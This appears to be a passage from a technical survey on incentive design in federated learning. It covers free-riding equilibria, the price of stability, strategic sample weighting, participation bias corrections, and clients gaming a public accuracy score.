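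Procaccia and colleagues use a version in which a client wants its error to stay below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The client gains 1 from meeting this target and loses a fixed amount for each sample. They also assume that every client could meet its target alone without losing more than it gains.

The main example has two clients, Alice and Bob, and two possible data points, A and B. Alice's data are 98% A and 2% B, while Bob's are 2% A and 98% B. Each wants to be 95% sure that the model's error is no higher than 1%. A model trained without B could be wrong on 2% of Alice's data, so she needs both points in the training data. Bob needs both for the same reason.

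If Alice and Bob each contribute one sample, the training data includes both points 96% of the time, and both targets are met with two samples. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 samples to make it likely enough that B is among them, so Bob saves one sample and Alice contributes 148 more. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the first, neither can stop contributing without missing the target. In the second, Bob already meets his target, and Alice would miss hers if she contributed less.

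Blum and colleagues trained a neural network on real images to test whether a client could contribute less data and still meet its accuracy target. They gave each of four clients 1,600 training images of handwritten letters, with harder images for two of the clients, and set every client a target of 70%. When all four used all their data, federated averaging met every target by the tenth pass in each of 100 runs. When one randomly chosen client used only a quarter of its data, that client still met its target 94% of the time. No client training alone could reach 70% with half of its data or less.

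Another algorithm repeatedly requests more samples from clients below their targets and fewer from the rest. In tests, a client that used a quarter of its data succeeded only 45% of the time under this algorithm, so it had much less to gain by holding back. But the algorithm requires a measure of the model's accuracy for each client. If clients report this themselves, they can contribute less by claiming to have reached their targets.

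The experimenters set how much data each client used, so these figures show how much data a client could get away with withholding, but not that any client would withhold it.

### Contributions that never settle

When clients have accuracy targets, there may be no stable set of contributions. Procaccia et al. and Blum et al. both prove this with three clients arranged in a ring. One sample from client 1 is enough for clients 1 and 2 to meet their targets, one from client 2 is enough for 2 and 3, and one from client 3 is enough for 3 and 1.

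At first, only client 1 contributes. Client 3 misses its target, so it contributes a sample. That sample also satisfies client 1, which stops contributing. Client 2 now misses its target and contributes, which lets client 3 stop, and the cycle continues around the ring forever. Two samples would be enough for every client, but whenever two clients are contributing, one of them can stop and still meet its target.

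Procaccia and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if clients can randomize their contributions. If a sample costs 0.1, each client in the ring contributes with probability 0.9. On average they supply 2.7 samples, although 2 would be enough, and each client still misses its target 1% of the time.

This matters most for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to join. Blum and colleagues show that a stable set of contributions exists if clients can adjust their amounts gradually, each client's own data always help it at some minimum rate, and small changes by others have only small effects. A hospital choosing between contributing 9,000 and 9,100 scans is closer to that case than to the ring.

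### The price of stability

The price of stability is the total contribution in the best equilibrium divided by the total at the joint optimum. A value of 1 means that self-interested clients can do as well as a planner if they reach the best equilibrium. For Alice and Bob it is 1, because contributing one sample each is both stable and optimal, but they might still end up in the other equilibrium.

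Even the best equilibrium can be bad. In an example adapted from Blum and colleagues, one general hospital and 100 specialist clinics each need 1 unit of useful data. Each institution's own data count in full. A unit from the general hospital counts as 0.1 for every clinic, and a unit from any clinic counts as 0.1 for the general hospital. The clinics' data are no use to one another.

The smallest total that satisfies everyone is 10 units, all collected by the general hospital. But the hospital needs only 1 unit for itself, so it would stop there, and the clinics would collect 0.9 each to make up the rest. Together, the clinics' data would be worth 9 units to the hospital, so it would stop collecting altogether, and each clinic would then have to collect a full unit. In the only equilibrium, the total is 100 units, ten times the optimum. Because the hospital's data are useful to all the clinics,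 their data are also useful to the hospital, so it doesn't need to collect its own.

In this kind of example, the price of stability grows with the square root of the number of clients. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it can also grow without limit with just two clients. In their construction, Bob meets his target with no data, so he contributes nothing in any equilibrium, even though a rare item in his data would spare Alice a lot of sampling.

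The ratio of samples needed at the best equilibrium to samples needed at the optimum has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Going by the sample counts in the proof, if clients want to be 95% sure, the tolerated error would have to be about one in six million before the best equilibrium needed even twice as many samples as the optimum. The square-root result is much more worrying for a real system, because a hundred clients is not an unusual number.

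Some cases involve no loss. When contributions add up, as they do for the hospital and the clinics, Blum and colleagues show that the price of stability is 1 if a unit of each client's own data is worth more to it than one unit from each of the other clients combined. No client can then rely entirely on the others' data, so every client contributes. The general hospital is far from meeting this condition, because one unit from each clinic would be worth ten units of its own.

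All of these prices depend on the assumption that accuracy above the target is worthless. Procaccia and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a client with a smooth trade-off between accuracy and cost behaves as if it had a target at the point where more accuracy stops being worth the cost. That is a reasonable description of one client's behavior, but it can hide the loss to the group.

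The ten clients in the easy problem would each stop at an accuracy of 0.930 if they worked alone. If that accuracy becomes their target, replacing their smooth utilities, they still collect 10,000 samples in total. That total is now also the joint optimum, because no client values accuracy above 0.930, so the price of stability is 1. With the original utilities, the joint optimum was 46,400 samples. A threshold model can therefore correctly predict how much clients contribute and still miss most of the shortfall.

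### Deciding whether to join

Some researchers treat each client's data as fixed and study only whether the client will join. This setting differs from free sharing because a client that stays out doesn't get the model.

*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) models clients that can split into groups, each training its own model. An arrangement is core stable if no set of clients would all prefer to leave and form a group together. If no client has more samples than the average noise in the data divided by the average dissimilarity between clients, one group containing everybody is core stable and the price of stability is 1. Clients with little, noisy or similar data therefore have good reason to stay together, while a client with plenty of clean data may do better elsewhere.

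In *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, Zal, Marchioro and Badia simulated ten clients to see how often all of them would join. They used two datasets, one of spam emails and one of body movements recorded by wearable sensors, and checked every group of two or more clients. A client preferred to join if the group's model was more accurate than its own. When all clients had good data, full participation was an equilibrium in at least 95 of 100 trials for every combination of dataset and model.

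They then corrupted some clients' data by adding noise, deleting values and changing labels. Full participation was still an equilibrium about 90% of the time if more than 40% of the clients had good data. It became less common as more clients had bad data, and was rarest when nine of the ten did, since the one client with good data had little to gain from the others.

These results are more encouraging than Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, but mainly because they leave out the theorem's two causes of under-contribution. In the simulations, joining costs nothing and a client that joins always contributes all its data. Clients also may not reach full participation, even though it is an equilibrium. With decision trees on the spam data, Zal and colleagues also found 90 cases of smaller stable groups, whose models had an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 92% for the full group. A client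 outside one of these small groups has no reason to join it alone, even though it would benefit if everybody joined.

### How real participants behave

There is very little evidence on whether real clients hold back data as these models predict. Testing this would require a federation's records of how much data each client could have supplied, what it cost and how much the client used, and published accounts of real projects don't provide them.

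The closest thing to field data comes from open training runs, which anyone with suitable hardware can join over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one that trained a large language model. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, so nearly a third of submissions went unused. The system's filter, Gauntlet, rejects updates that seem poor or copied from someone else, but the averages don't distinguish cheating from honest failures.

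Gauntlet is also a payment scheme. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run in which Gauntlet paid participants in tokens according to the value of their updates, estimated by comparing the model's loss before and after each one. Gauntlet also checked that participants did their own computations, so its designers evidently expected some copying. People who join to earn tokens may behave quite differently from a hospital that wants a better model.

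Accounts from health care suggest that cost per sample is often not the main obstacle. In the commentary *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, members of a network that linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries between 2022 and 2025 report that success depended far more on governance, trust and communication between disciplines than on algorithms. In interviews for *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a health care study that includes a case from Thailand, one expert said that doctors dislike sharing data because it exposes how they reason and treat patients. Better incentives for hospitals were among the most common suggestions. The interviews were about data sharing in general, and people's opinions about incentives are weak evidence of how they would respond to them.

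This reluctance could be included in $c$ as a cost of supplying data, but the model requires costs to rise steadily with each sample, and this one probably doesn't. A hospital whose lawyers refuse permission contributes nothing, and once they have agreed, it may be hardly more reluctant to share ten thousand records than to share one.

Economists have much better evidence from public goods games, in which people choose how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. The incentives are much like those for contributing data to a freely shared model. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Letting players punish one another raised the group's welfare by as much as 43% in some versions and lowered it by as much as 44%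 in others. If details of the game can matter that much to people playing for money, it would be unwise to predict the behaviour of hospitals or phone owners from a utility function alone.

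## How chosen amounts change the objective the server trains on

In federated averaging, a client's sample count sets its weight in the average. When clients choose how much data to use, they therefore influence which loss the training minimises, and this can harm the server even when there is plenty of data.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and the server cares equally about the populations of two clients. Client A's ideal value of w is 0, client B's is 1, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. The server's loss is

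$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$$

which is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If A contributes 800 samples and B contributes 200, the training minimises $0.8w^2 + 0.2(w-1)^2$ instead and arrives at w = 0.2. The server's loss there is 0.34, an excess of 0.09.

If both clients contributed ten times as much data, the model would still be at 0.2, because only the proportions matter. More data from A alone increases the excess loss. If A doubles its contribution to 1,600 samples, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,800, the model moves to 0.11, and the excess loss reaches 0.15. If the server pays per sample, this is a Goodhart distortion. Checking the counts would not reveal it, because every sample is genuine.

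A four-to-one split can come from a much smaller difference in costs. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, use the payoff

$$a_i = 1 - \Big(1 + \sum_j r_{ij}s_j\Big)^{-\beta}$$

where $s_j$ is client j's sample count, $r_{ij}$ is how useful its samples are to client i (1 for a client's own), and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. Let β be 1, and let each client's samples be half as useful to the other. If a sample costs A 1.23 millionths of a unit of payoff and costs B 2.77 millionths, A would collect 900 samples alone and B would collect 600. Pooling those amounts would put the model at 0.4, with an excess loss of only 0.01. But once they share, A's data do part of B's work, and B cuts back further than A does. The only equilibrium is 800 and 200.

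This payoff depends on the number of useful samples but not on where the weighting puts the model. At w = 0.2, B's own loss is 0.64, and B could reduce it by contributing more. If clients cared only about pulling the model towards themselves, each would contribute all its data, and the weights would reflect their dataset sizes.

### A training algorithm with a game inside it

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian build the clients' choice of amount into the training. Client i chooses a sample count $N_i$ between a minimum and a maximum so as to make its cost minus its payoff, $c_i(N) - a_i(N)$, as low as possible. The server's problem is then

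$$\min_x \sum_i p_i(N^*)\, f_i(x), \qquad p_i(N) = \frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j}$$

where x is the model, $f_i$ is client i's loss, and $N^*$ is the Nash equilibrium of the game.

Nobody knows $N^*$ in advance, so their algorithm, IncentFedAvg, looks for the equilibrium and the model at the same time. At the start of a round, the server sends out the current model and a list of all the clients' current sample counts. Each client draws a random subset of its data of the listed size and takes H steps of gradient descent on it. The client then works out whether using slightly more data would raise its payoff by more than its cost, and adjusts its count accordingly:

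$$N_i \leftarrow N_i - \tilde\gamma\left(\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial N_i} - \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial N_i}\right)$$

If the result falls outside the permitted range, the client uses the nearest permitted value. It sends its trained model and new count to the server. The server recalculates the weights from the clients' counts, without verifying them, and averages the models. The weights therefore depend on the amounts clients plan to use next, though this makes little difference once the counts settle.

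### What the guarantees cover

The strength of the guarantees depends on the game. Let $g(N)$ be the list of the clients' marginal costs minus their marginal payoffs. The game is strongly monotone if, for some positive μ and any two sets of contributions N and N′,

$$(g(N) - g(N'))\cdot(N - N') \ge \mu\,\|N - N'\|^2.$$

Roughly, the pull back towards the equilibrium grows with the distance from it. There is then exactly one equilibrium, and Maleki and colleagues prove that the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. If the clients' losses are convex (bowl-shaped), the model approaches the lowest possible weighted loss. For other losses, including those of neural networks, the guarantee is only that the gradient of the weighted loss approaches zero. In both cases, halving the tolerated error can quadruple the number of rounds.

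A merely monotone game satisfies the same condition with μ = 0, and it can have many equilibria. In that case, the algorithm adds a gradually fading term that steers clients towards the equilibrium that minimizes a chosen function h, which is meant to represent the loss of social welfare. The guarantee for the model is weaker here because it holds only in the limit and assumes that the sample counts converge.

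All of these guarantees concern the loss weighted by the equilibrium contributions. If those contributions are 800 and 200, IncentFedAvg will take the two-client model to 0.2, where its error under the theorem is zero. The server still has an excess loss of 0.09, and further training will not reduce it. The theorems show that training can converge while clients choose their own amounts, but the server might not have chosen the resulting model.

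### Linear payoffs send clients to their limits

The paper's main example does not satisfy strong monotonicity. In its "random discovery" payoff, a client gains from every sample that anyone draws, in proportion to how common that sample's class is in the client's own data. A client's average payoff from one of its own samples is $\sum_c q_{ic}^2$, where $q_{ic}$ is the share of class c in its data. The cost per sample is also constant, so $g(N)$ is the same for all N and the left side of the condition is always zero. A client contributes its maximum if its payoff per sample exceeds its cost, and its minimum if the cost is higher. Other clients' contributions don't affect this choice, so the example also leaves out free-riding.

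This payoff favours narrow data. A client whose images all show the same digit gains 1 from each sample of its own, while a client with equal numbers of all ten digits gains 0.1. If contributing a sample subtracts 0.3 from a client's payoff, the first client contributes everything and the second as little as it can. The reverse would be better for a server training a model to recognise all ten digits.

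The main experiments use these linear functions. To make the game strongly monotone, Maleki and colleagues add a regularising term with a constant of 0.00001. If this is the usual quadratic penalty, a client with a net gain of 0.1 per sample before the penalty will stop at 10,000 samples. Halving the constant would raise that to 20,000, if the client had that many. The equilibrium therefore depends heavily on a constant unrelated to the clients' circumstances.

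They trained models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The sample counts converged on both datasets. The loss fell fastest per round with 20 local steps and slowest with one. They report only loss curves, without accuracy figures or a comparison with fixed weights, so the results don't show how much the strategic weighting worsened the trained models.

A second MNIST experiment dropped the regularising term. Its five clients could contribute up to 15,000, 8,000, 18,000, 6,000 and 13,000 samples. Within about 1,000 rounds, the first, third and fifth reached their maximum and the other two went to zero, as expected with linear functions, for a total of 46,000 samples out of a possible 60,000. The three remaining clients had weights of about 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. The other two had no weight in the final objective, so it did not reward the model for learning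 any handwriting style that appears only in their data.

The game has only one equilibrium unless some client's payoff per sample exactly equals its cost, yet the paper presents this outcome as the equilibrium that is best for welfare. The algorithm also minimises the function h, which rises with the total amount of data, so it pushes clients to contribute less. This might be why two clients left. In the first experiment, no client's cost exceeded its payoff, and if the costs were drawn the same way here, all five clients should have ended at their maximum contribution.

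Another test replaces the linear payoff with a power law and makes each client's cost equal to the sum of the others' payoffs. Two clients reportedly climbed to their maximum while three dropped to zero. That can't be an equilibrium of the game as described, because a client stays at its maximum only if its marginal payoff is at least as large as those of the other four combined, which can't be true of two clients at once.

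### When size weighting does no harm

If all clients' data come from the same distribution, their losses have the same minimum and any set of weights leads to it. This also holds when the data differ, as long as one set of parameters is ideal for every client. Size weighting is also harmless if the clients' full datasets together represent the target population and every client uses the same fraction of its data.

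With many clients, the differences may also average out if the amount each client contributes is unrelated to the kind of data it holds. This is much less likely when clients choose the amounts strategically, because the cost of data often depends on its kind.

Size weighting can be better when clients differ only slightly, because it uses the samples efficiently. Suppose each sample equals its client's ideal value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. With 800 and 200 samples, the size-weighted average has a variance of $0.001\sigma^2$. Equal weights raise this to about $0.0016\sigma^2$, because B's 200 samples then carry half the weight. If the clients' ideals are a distance d apart, size weighting adds a squared bias of $0.09d^2$. It gives the lower expected loss only if d is less than about 0.08σ, so even a modest difference between the clients favours equal weights.

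### Fixed weights and uneven attendance

The simplest correction is for the server to weight clients by their share of the population it wants to serve instead of by sample count. In the two-client example, this gives the correct answer of 0.5. It also stops clients from gaining influence by adding samples or claiming to have more. But B keeps half the weight even if it uses only ten samples, which makes the model very noisy, and if B contributes nothing, no choice of weights can make up for the missing data. The server also has to know the size of each client's population.

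Fixed weights do not keep the objective fixed when clients choose how often to join. In *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, Wang and Ji (2023) prove that if client n has weight $\omega_n$ and joins each round independently with probability $p_n$, federated averaging minimises the clients' losses weighted by $\omega_n p_n$. If A and B have equal weights but A joins 80% of rounds and B joins 20%, the model ends up at 0.2 again.

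Setting $\omega_n = 1/p_n$ cancels the effect, but the server usually doesn't know $p_n$. In Wang and Ji's algorithm, FedAU, each client estimates its own weight from the average number of rounds between its appearances. A client that joins every fifth round gets a weight of 5. One long gap early in training could produce an extreme weight, so the algorithm cuts gaps off at K rounds. With K = 50, a client that joins every 100 rounds records two gaps of 50 and gets half the weight it needs. A lower K makes the weights steadier but biases the model further against clients that rarely join.

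FedAU works with secure aggregation because each client multiplies its update by its weight before sending it. But a client could exaggerate its weight to gain influence, and under secure aggregation the server would not see the exaggeration.

Whether a client joins a round can also depend on whether it joined earlier ones. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) studies systems that make clients wait a minimum number of rounds before rejoining. Clients that join more often still dominate the average, but the paper provides an algorithm that removes this bias for any waiting time.

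### Prices that leave the model unbiased

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, combine this kind of weighting with payments. Let $a_n$ be client n's share of all the data and $q_n$ the probability with which it chooses to join a round. The server updates the model by

$$w_{new} = w + \sum_{n\ \text{joined}} \frac{a_n}{q_n}(w_n - w)$$

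where $w_n$ is the model that client n sends back. Client n's change has a multiplier of $a_n/q_n$ but enters with probability $q_n$, so on average it counts with weight $a_n$, just as it would if everybody joined every round. This is true for any participation level above zero, so the prices don't have to make clients join equally often.

Infrequent participation still makes training noisier. If B has half the data and joins 20% of rounds, its multiplier is 2.5. Suppose the model is at 0.5, only B joins, and its local training goes all the way to 1. The server then moves the model to 1.75, far beyond what either client wants, and later rounds have to bring it back. Small training steps soften these jumps. For strongly convex losses, Luo and colleagues show that the expected excess loss after R rounds is at most

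$$\frac{\beta}{R} + \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_n \frac{1-q_n}{q_n}\,(a_n G_n)^2$$

where $G_n$ limits the size of client n's gradients and α and β do not depend on participation. The factor $(1-q_n)/q_n$ is 0 for a client that always joins, 4 for one that joins 20% of rounds, and 99 for one that joins 1%. Training for longer reduces this error, unlike the excess loss of 0.09 from biased weights.

The server offers each client a price for its participation level and chooses the prices that minimise the bound within a budget. Joining at level $q_n$ costs the client $c_n q_n^2$. If clients have no use for the model and all receive the same price, a client whose $c_n is eight times another's joins one-eighth as often. Under the optimal prices, it is offered four times the other's price and joins half as often. Clients that value the model get lower prices, and some pay the server.

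Luo and colleagues tested the prices against two simpler schemes with the same budget on 40 Raspberry Pi computers, and measured how long each took to reach a target accuracy.

| Dataset | Optimal prices | Prices by data size | Same price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| MNIST | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| EMNIST letters | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

The comparison varies only the prices, so it measures the speed of training and not how much bias the weighting removes.

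The scheme assumes the server knows each client's costs, how much data the client has and how much it values the model. The scheme corrects for how often clients join but not for how much of their data they use, so a client could collect its payment and train on a fraction of its samples. The server also needs an estimate of $G_n$, and Luo and colleagues suggest that clients report the sizes of their gradients. Clients with larger gradients generally get higher prices, so clients have a reason to overstate those sizes.

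*A Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism for Dynamic Client Participation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the server knows the clients' costs. The server offers a menu of contracts, each combining a participation level with a reward, and designs it so that every client does best by picking the contract meant for its cost. When the budget is tight, the server pays the clients with the highest costs no more than their costs, but it must pay all the others extra so that they don't pick a different contract. In tests on three datasets, Lu and colleagues report accuracy within 0.9% of full participation and 12.9% better performance than other methods with the same budget.

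An unbiased model needs every client to join sometimes, so the server has to pay even the most expensive ones. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) argue in *JSAM* that this can be a poor use of the budget. In their setting, clients protect their privacy by adding noise to their updates, and the server pays them to add less. Their mechanism favours clients that are less sensitive about privacy and may exclude the most sensitive ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it achieved up to 15% better test accuracy than unbiased selection.

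Accepting some bias to reduce noise is reasonable in principle, just as weighting clients by dataset size is better when clients are nearly alike. But average accuracy can improve while the model gets worse for the people who care most about privacy. If their data differ from everyone else's, the test set must include enough data from people like them to reveal the decline.

### Clients that never join

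Inverse weighting can't correct for clients whose chance of joining is zero. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates enrolment, which determines whether the server can ever reach a client, from participation in a particular round. A client's probability of inclusion is the product of its enrolment and participation probabilities, and the correct weight is the inverse of that product. In simulations with synthetic data, correcting only for participation left the model further from the target as enrolment became more selective. Correcting for both brought it close to the result obtained with the true probabilities.

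The server rarely has individual records of clients that never enrolled. Morishita's fallback is calibration, in which the server adjusts the weights until the enrolled clients match known totals for the whole population. In the earlier example, the federation went from 10 city and 10 rural hospitals to 25 city and 3 rural after the server introduced a flat fee. If half of the target population is rural, each remaining rural hospital gets a weight of 16.7% and each city hospital 2%. If the hospitals' updates are equally noisy, the weighted average of all 28 is about as noisy as an equal average of 11.

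Calibration also assumes that the three rural hospitals that stayed are like the seven that left. They may well differ, because the fee covered the costs of the three that stayed, perhaps because they are larger or keep better records. In general, the method needs clients with the same observed characteristics to send similar updates on average, whether or not they join. Morishita shows that wrong weights can leave an error that no amount of training removes. This error is proportional to the square of the error in the weights and to the square of the differences between the clients' gradients, so it disappears if the gradients are the same.

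The server may not be able to detect the problem from the updates it receives. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) studies weights that the server calculates from how much clients disagree with one another. Absences do not harm these weights if they are unrelated to the clients' biases. But if the absent clients all differ from the rest in the same way, the remaining clients can agree perfectly on the wrong target. The paper calls the lack of such a pattern "an assumption about the deployment that the data cannot check". Finding out who is missing requires information from outside the training, such as a national register of hospitals to compare with the server's list of clients.

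## Cheap data in place of useful data

Even if the server corrects its weights and every client joins, each client still decides which of its data to use. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar decision by a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured parts makes the worker try harder at them but takes time away from the rest. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines they share.

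### A client with 100 hours

Suppose a hospital has 100 hours to prepare records for training. A common record takes 1 hour and is worth 1 to the server. A rare one takes 4 hours and is worth 6; it takes longer because a specialist has to check it. The server pays 2 per record.

| | Records | Client's pay | Value to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common records only | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Rare records only | 25 | 50 | 150 |

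A hospital that wants the money will supply the common records. Raising the price to 20 per record doesn't help, because 100 common records still earn four times as much as 25 rare ones. Checking the count doesn't help either, since all 100 records are genuine. If the hospital used to supply 25 rare records for its own reasons, the payment has quadrupled the number of records, which is what it rewards, and cut the value to the server by a third.

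The server could instead set two prices. Rare records take four times as long to prepare, so the hospital will choose them if the server pays more than four times as much for them as for common ones. At 2 for a common record and 9 for a rare one, for instance, the hospital can earn 200 from 100 common records or 225 from 25 rare ones. But the server then has to recognise a rare record. If it relies on the hospital's own labels, the hospital can prepare 100 common records, call them rare and collect 900. The records stay at the hospital, so the server often has little other evidence.

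### When to pay less for the count

A server that can't recognise rare records can still reduce what it pays for the count. For a client that isn't averse to risk and does some of both kinds of work, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the client's cost of effort, is the time the client takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour it spends on the measured one. The best rate is therefore the value of an extra hour on the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

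In the hospital's case, an hour is worth 1 on common records and 1.5 on rare ones. If each extra hour on common records displaces half an hour on rare ones, the server should pay only 0.25 per hour of common work. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the formula gives −0.2, so the server would want to charge for common records. The hospital could avoid the charge by handing in fewer of them, so the server's best option is to pay nothing per common record, even though it can count the records perfectly. Conversely, if cataloguing common records makes the rare ones easier to find, the server should pay more for common records than they are worth in themselves.

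The paper's best-known result is that a fixed wage can be better than any incentive pay when the worker can move time freely between the tasks and the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. Any reward for the measured task then makes the worker abandon the other one. The result depends on the worker being willing to put in some hours without incentive pay and not minding how the employer divides them between the tasks.

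That assumption is reasonable for only some clients. In the example, common records have some value on their own, so a flat fee beats payment per record only if the hospital would willingly spend at least 67 hours on rare records. A hospital that treats the rare disease and needs the model might do that, but a client that joins only for an attendance fee would not.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A server could pay general hospitals for each common record and give specialist centres a fixed grant for rare ones. The centres would then have no per-record payment to encourage them to favour common cases, but they would still need their own reason to do the work.

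Another possible remedy is to add more measures. *MURIM* (2025) argues that rewarding any single factor can lead clients to share too much or to misreport, and proposes a reward that combines privacy, fairness, reliability and resources. By the multitask argument, this helps only if the added measures cover what clients would otherwise neglect, and none of these four necessarily distinguishes a rare record from a common one.

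### Nine clients that ignored half the classes

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of neglecting unmeasured data on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They called the first five classes (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats) the head and the other five (sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots) the tail. The public score covered only the head. Researchers usually use "tail" for rare classes, but these were no rarer than the others.

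Thirty clients each held images from all ten classes, in slightly different proportions. They all took part in each of the 40 rounds of federated averaging used to train a small neural network. In one run, every client was honest. In the other, nine clients (30%) discarded their tail images or gave them very little weight. The server published the model's accuracy on a set of head images and kept its test of the tail classes hidden. The results are averages over the last ten rounds.

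| | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public head score | 0.868 | 0.972 |
| Overall test accuracy | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| Tail accuracy on the hidden test | 0.898 | 0.862 |

Tail accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, a price of gaming of 4%, but an operator who saw only the first two rows would think the model had improved.

The public score also exaggerates the improvement on the head classes. Fashion-MNIST's test set has the same number of images in each class, so overall accuracy is the average of head and tail accuracy. Head accuracy on the test set must therefore have risen from 0.856 to 0.914, or 5.8 points, while the public score rose by 10.4. The other 4.6 points appeared only on the public images. Kim and colleagues say that the gaming clients overfitted to those images, which would explain the gap, but in their detailed description these clients train only on their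 own head images.

Throwing away data improved overall accuracy, probably because shirts look like T-shirts, pullovers and coats. A model trained on fewer shirts will more often label a doubtful garment a T-shirt or a coat, and it will be right whenever the garment belongs to a head class. If shirts account for the whole loss across the five tail classes, their accuracy fell by 18 points. The paper gives no figures for individual classes, so this is a guess. It does report a similar pattern after swapping some classes between head and tail.

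### Would a client choose to do this?

The experimenters programmed the nine clients to neglect the tail and gave them no rewards. The experiment therefore shows how this behaviour affects a model, but not that a reward would cause it.

If the server paid every client 1 for each point of the public score, all thirty clients, including the honest ones, would collect 10.4 for the points that the nine gaming clients added. Each gaming client added about 1.2 points if their effects add up evenly, so a client deciding whether to game the score would gain only that 1.2, plus the time it saves by training on half as many images. It would lose about 0.4 points of tail accuracy, which matters more to some clients than to others. A company that sells only coats would probably game the score, and a shoe shop would not.

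The choice also depends on the payment rule. If clients were paid per sample, dropping half of their images would halve their income, so they would have no reason to game the scheme this way.

An experiment can only show how people respond if it gives them a choice. *A Multi-Player Game for Studying Federated Learning Incentive Schemes* proposes FedGame, a game in which human players act as participants and choose their actions under different schemes. An experiment that combined such choices with real training could measure both the response to a reward and the resulting damage.

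Whether the nine clients did any harm depends on the server's objective. Kim and colleagues define welfare as tail accuracy, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. Their definition is meant for settings where minority or safety-critical cases matter most but public reports emphasise headline performance. If the server's objective weights all ten classes equally, the gaming clients improved the model by 1.1 points, so there was no Goodhart distortion.

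A server could also give the tail a share v of the weight in its objective and the head the rest. Using the test accuracies, gaming is harmful if

$$3.6\,v > 5.8\,(1-v)$$

which means that the tail must have more than about 62% of the weight. That would be reasonable in a hospital network set up to detect rare diseases. For a clothing classifier it needs some justification.

The main comparison uses one pair of runs with the same random seeds. Kim and colleagues say that the pattern also appeared with other seeds and with 20% or 40% of clients gaming, but they give no figures for those runs.

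### Adding the missing classes to the score

A further experiment changed the public score to include tail accuracy:

$$M(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,M_{head} + \lambda\,M_{tail}$$

Again, 30% of the clients neglected the tail in the gaming runs. The figures for λ = 0 differ from the earlier ones because the data were divided among the clients differently and tail accuracy was measured on the clients' own data.

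| λ | Public score, honest | Public score, gaming | Tail accuracy, honest | Tail accuracy, gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.892 | 0.840 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.847 |
| 0.6 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.851 |

Gaming raises the score by 4.7 points when the score includes no tail images. The gain drops to 1.8 points at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.6 the score falls slightly, so a client paid by the score would have no reason to neglect the tail except to save training time. As with paying more than four times as much for a rare record, the reward for the neglected part has to outweigh the gain from neglecting it, but it doesn't have to be the only reward.

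Gaming still lowers tail accuracy by 2.9 points at λ = 0.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that a better-aligned score reduces the risk without eliminating it. But these clients kept neglecting the tail only because they were programmed to, so the experiment can't show how much harm would remain among clients that respond to the score.

The fall in the loss, from 5.2 points to 2.9, is also hard to interpret. Changing λ changes what the server measures, and honest clients ignore the score, so their tail accuracy should have been the same in all three runs. Instead it fell by 1.2 points. In the gaming runs, tail accuracy rose by about the same amount, and these two changes account for the whole reduction. They could be ordinary variation between runs, in which case differences of a point or so mean very little. Otherwise the score must have affected training in some way that the paper doesn't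 describe.

### Rewarding diversity

Including the tail in the score requires knowing in advance which classes clients might neglect. The server could instead reward diverse data in general. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* studies this idea in a model where clients choose both what kinds of records to collect and how many.

The server fits a linear model, $y = \theta^\top x + e$, where x describes the kind of record, y is the outcome and e is noise. If the clients together collect $w_i$ records of kind i, the data contain the information

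$$\mathbf{M}(w) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i x_i^\top$$

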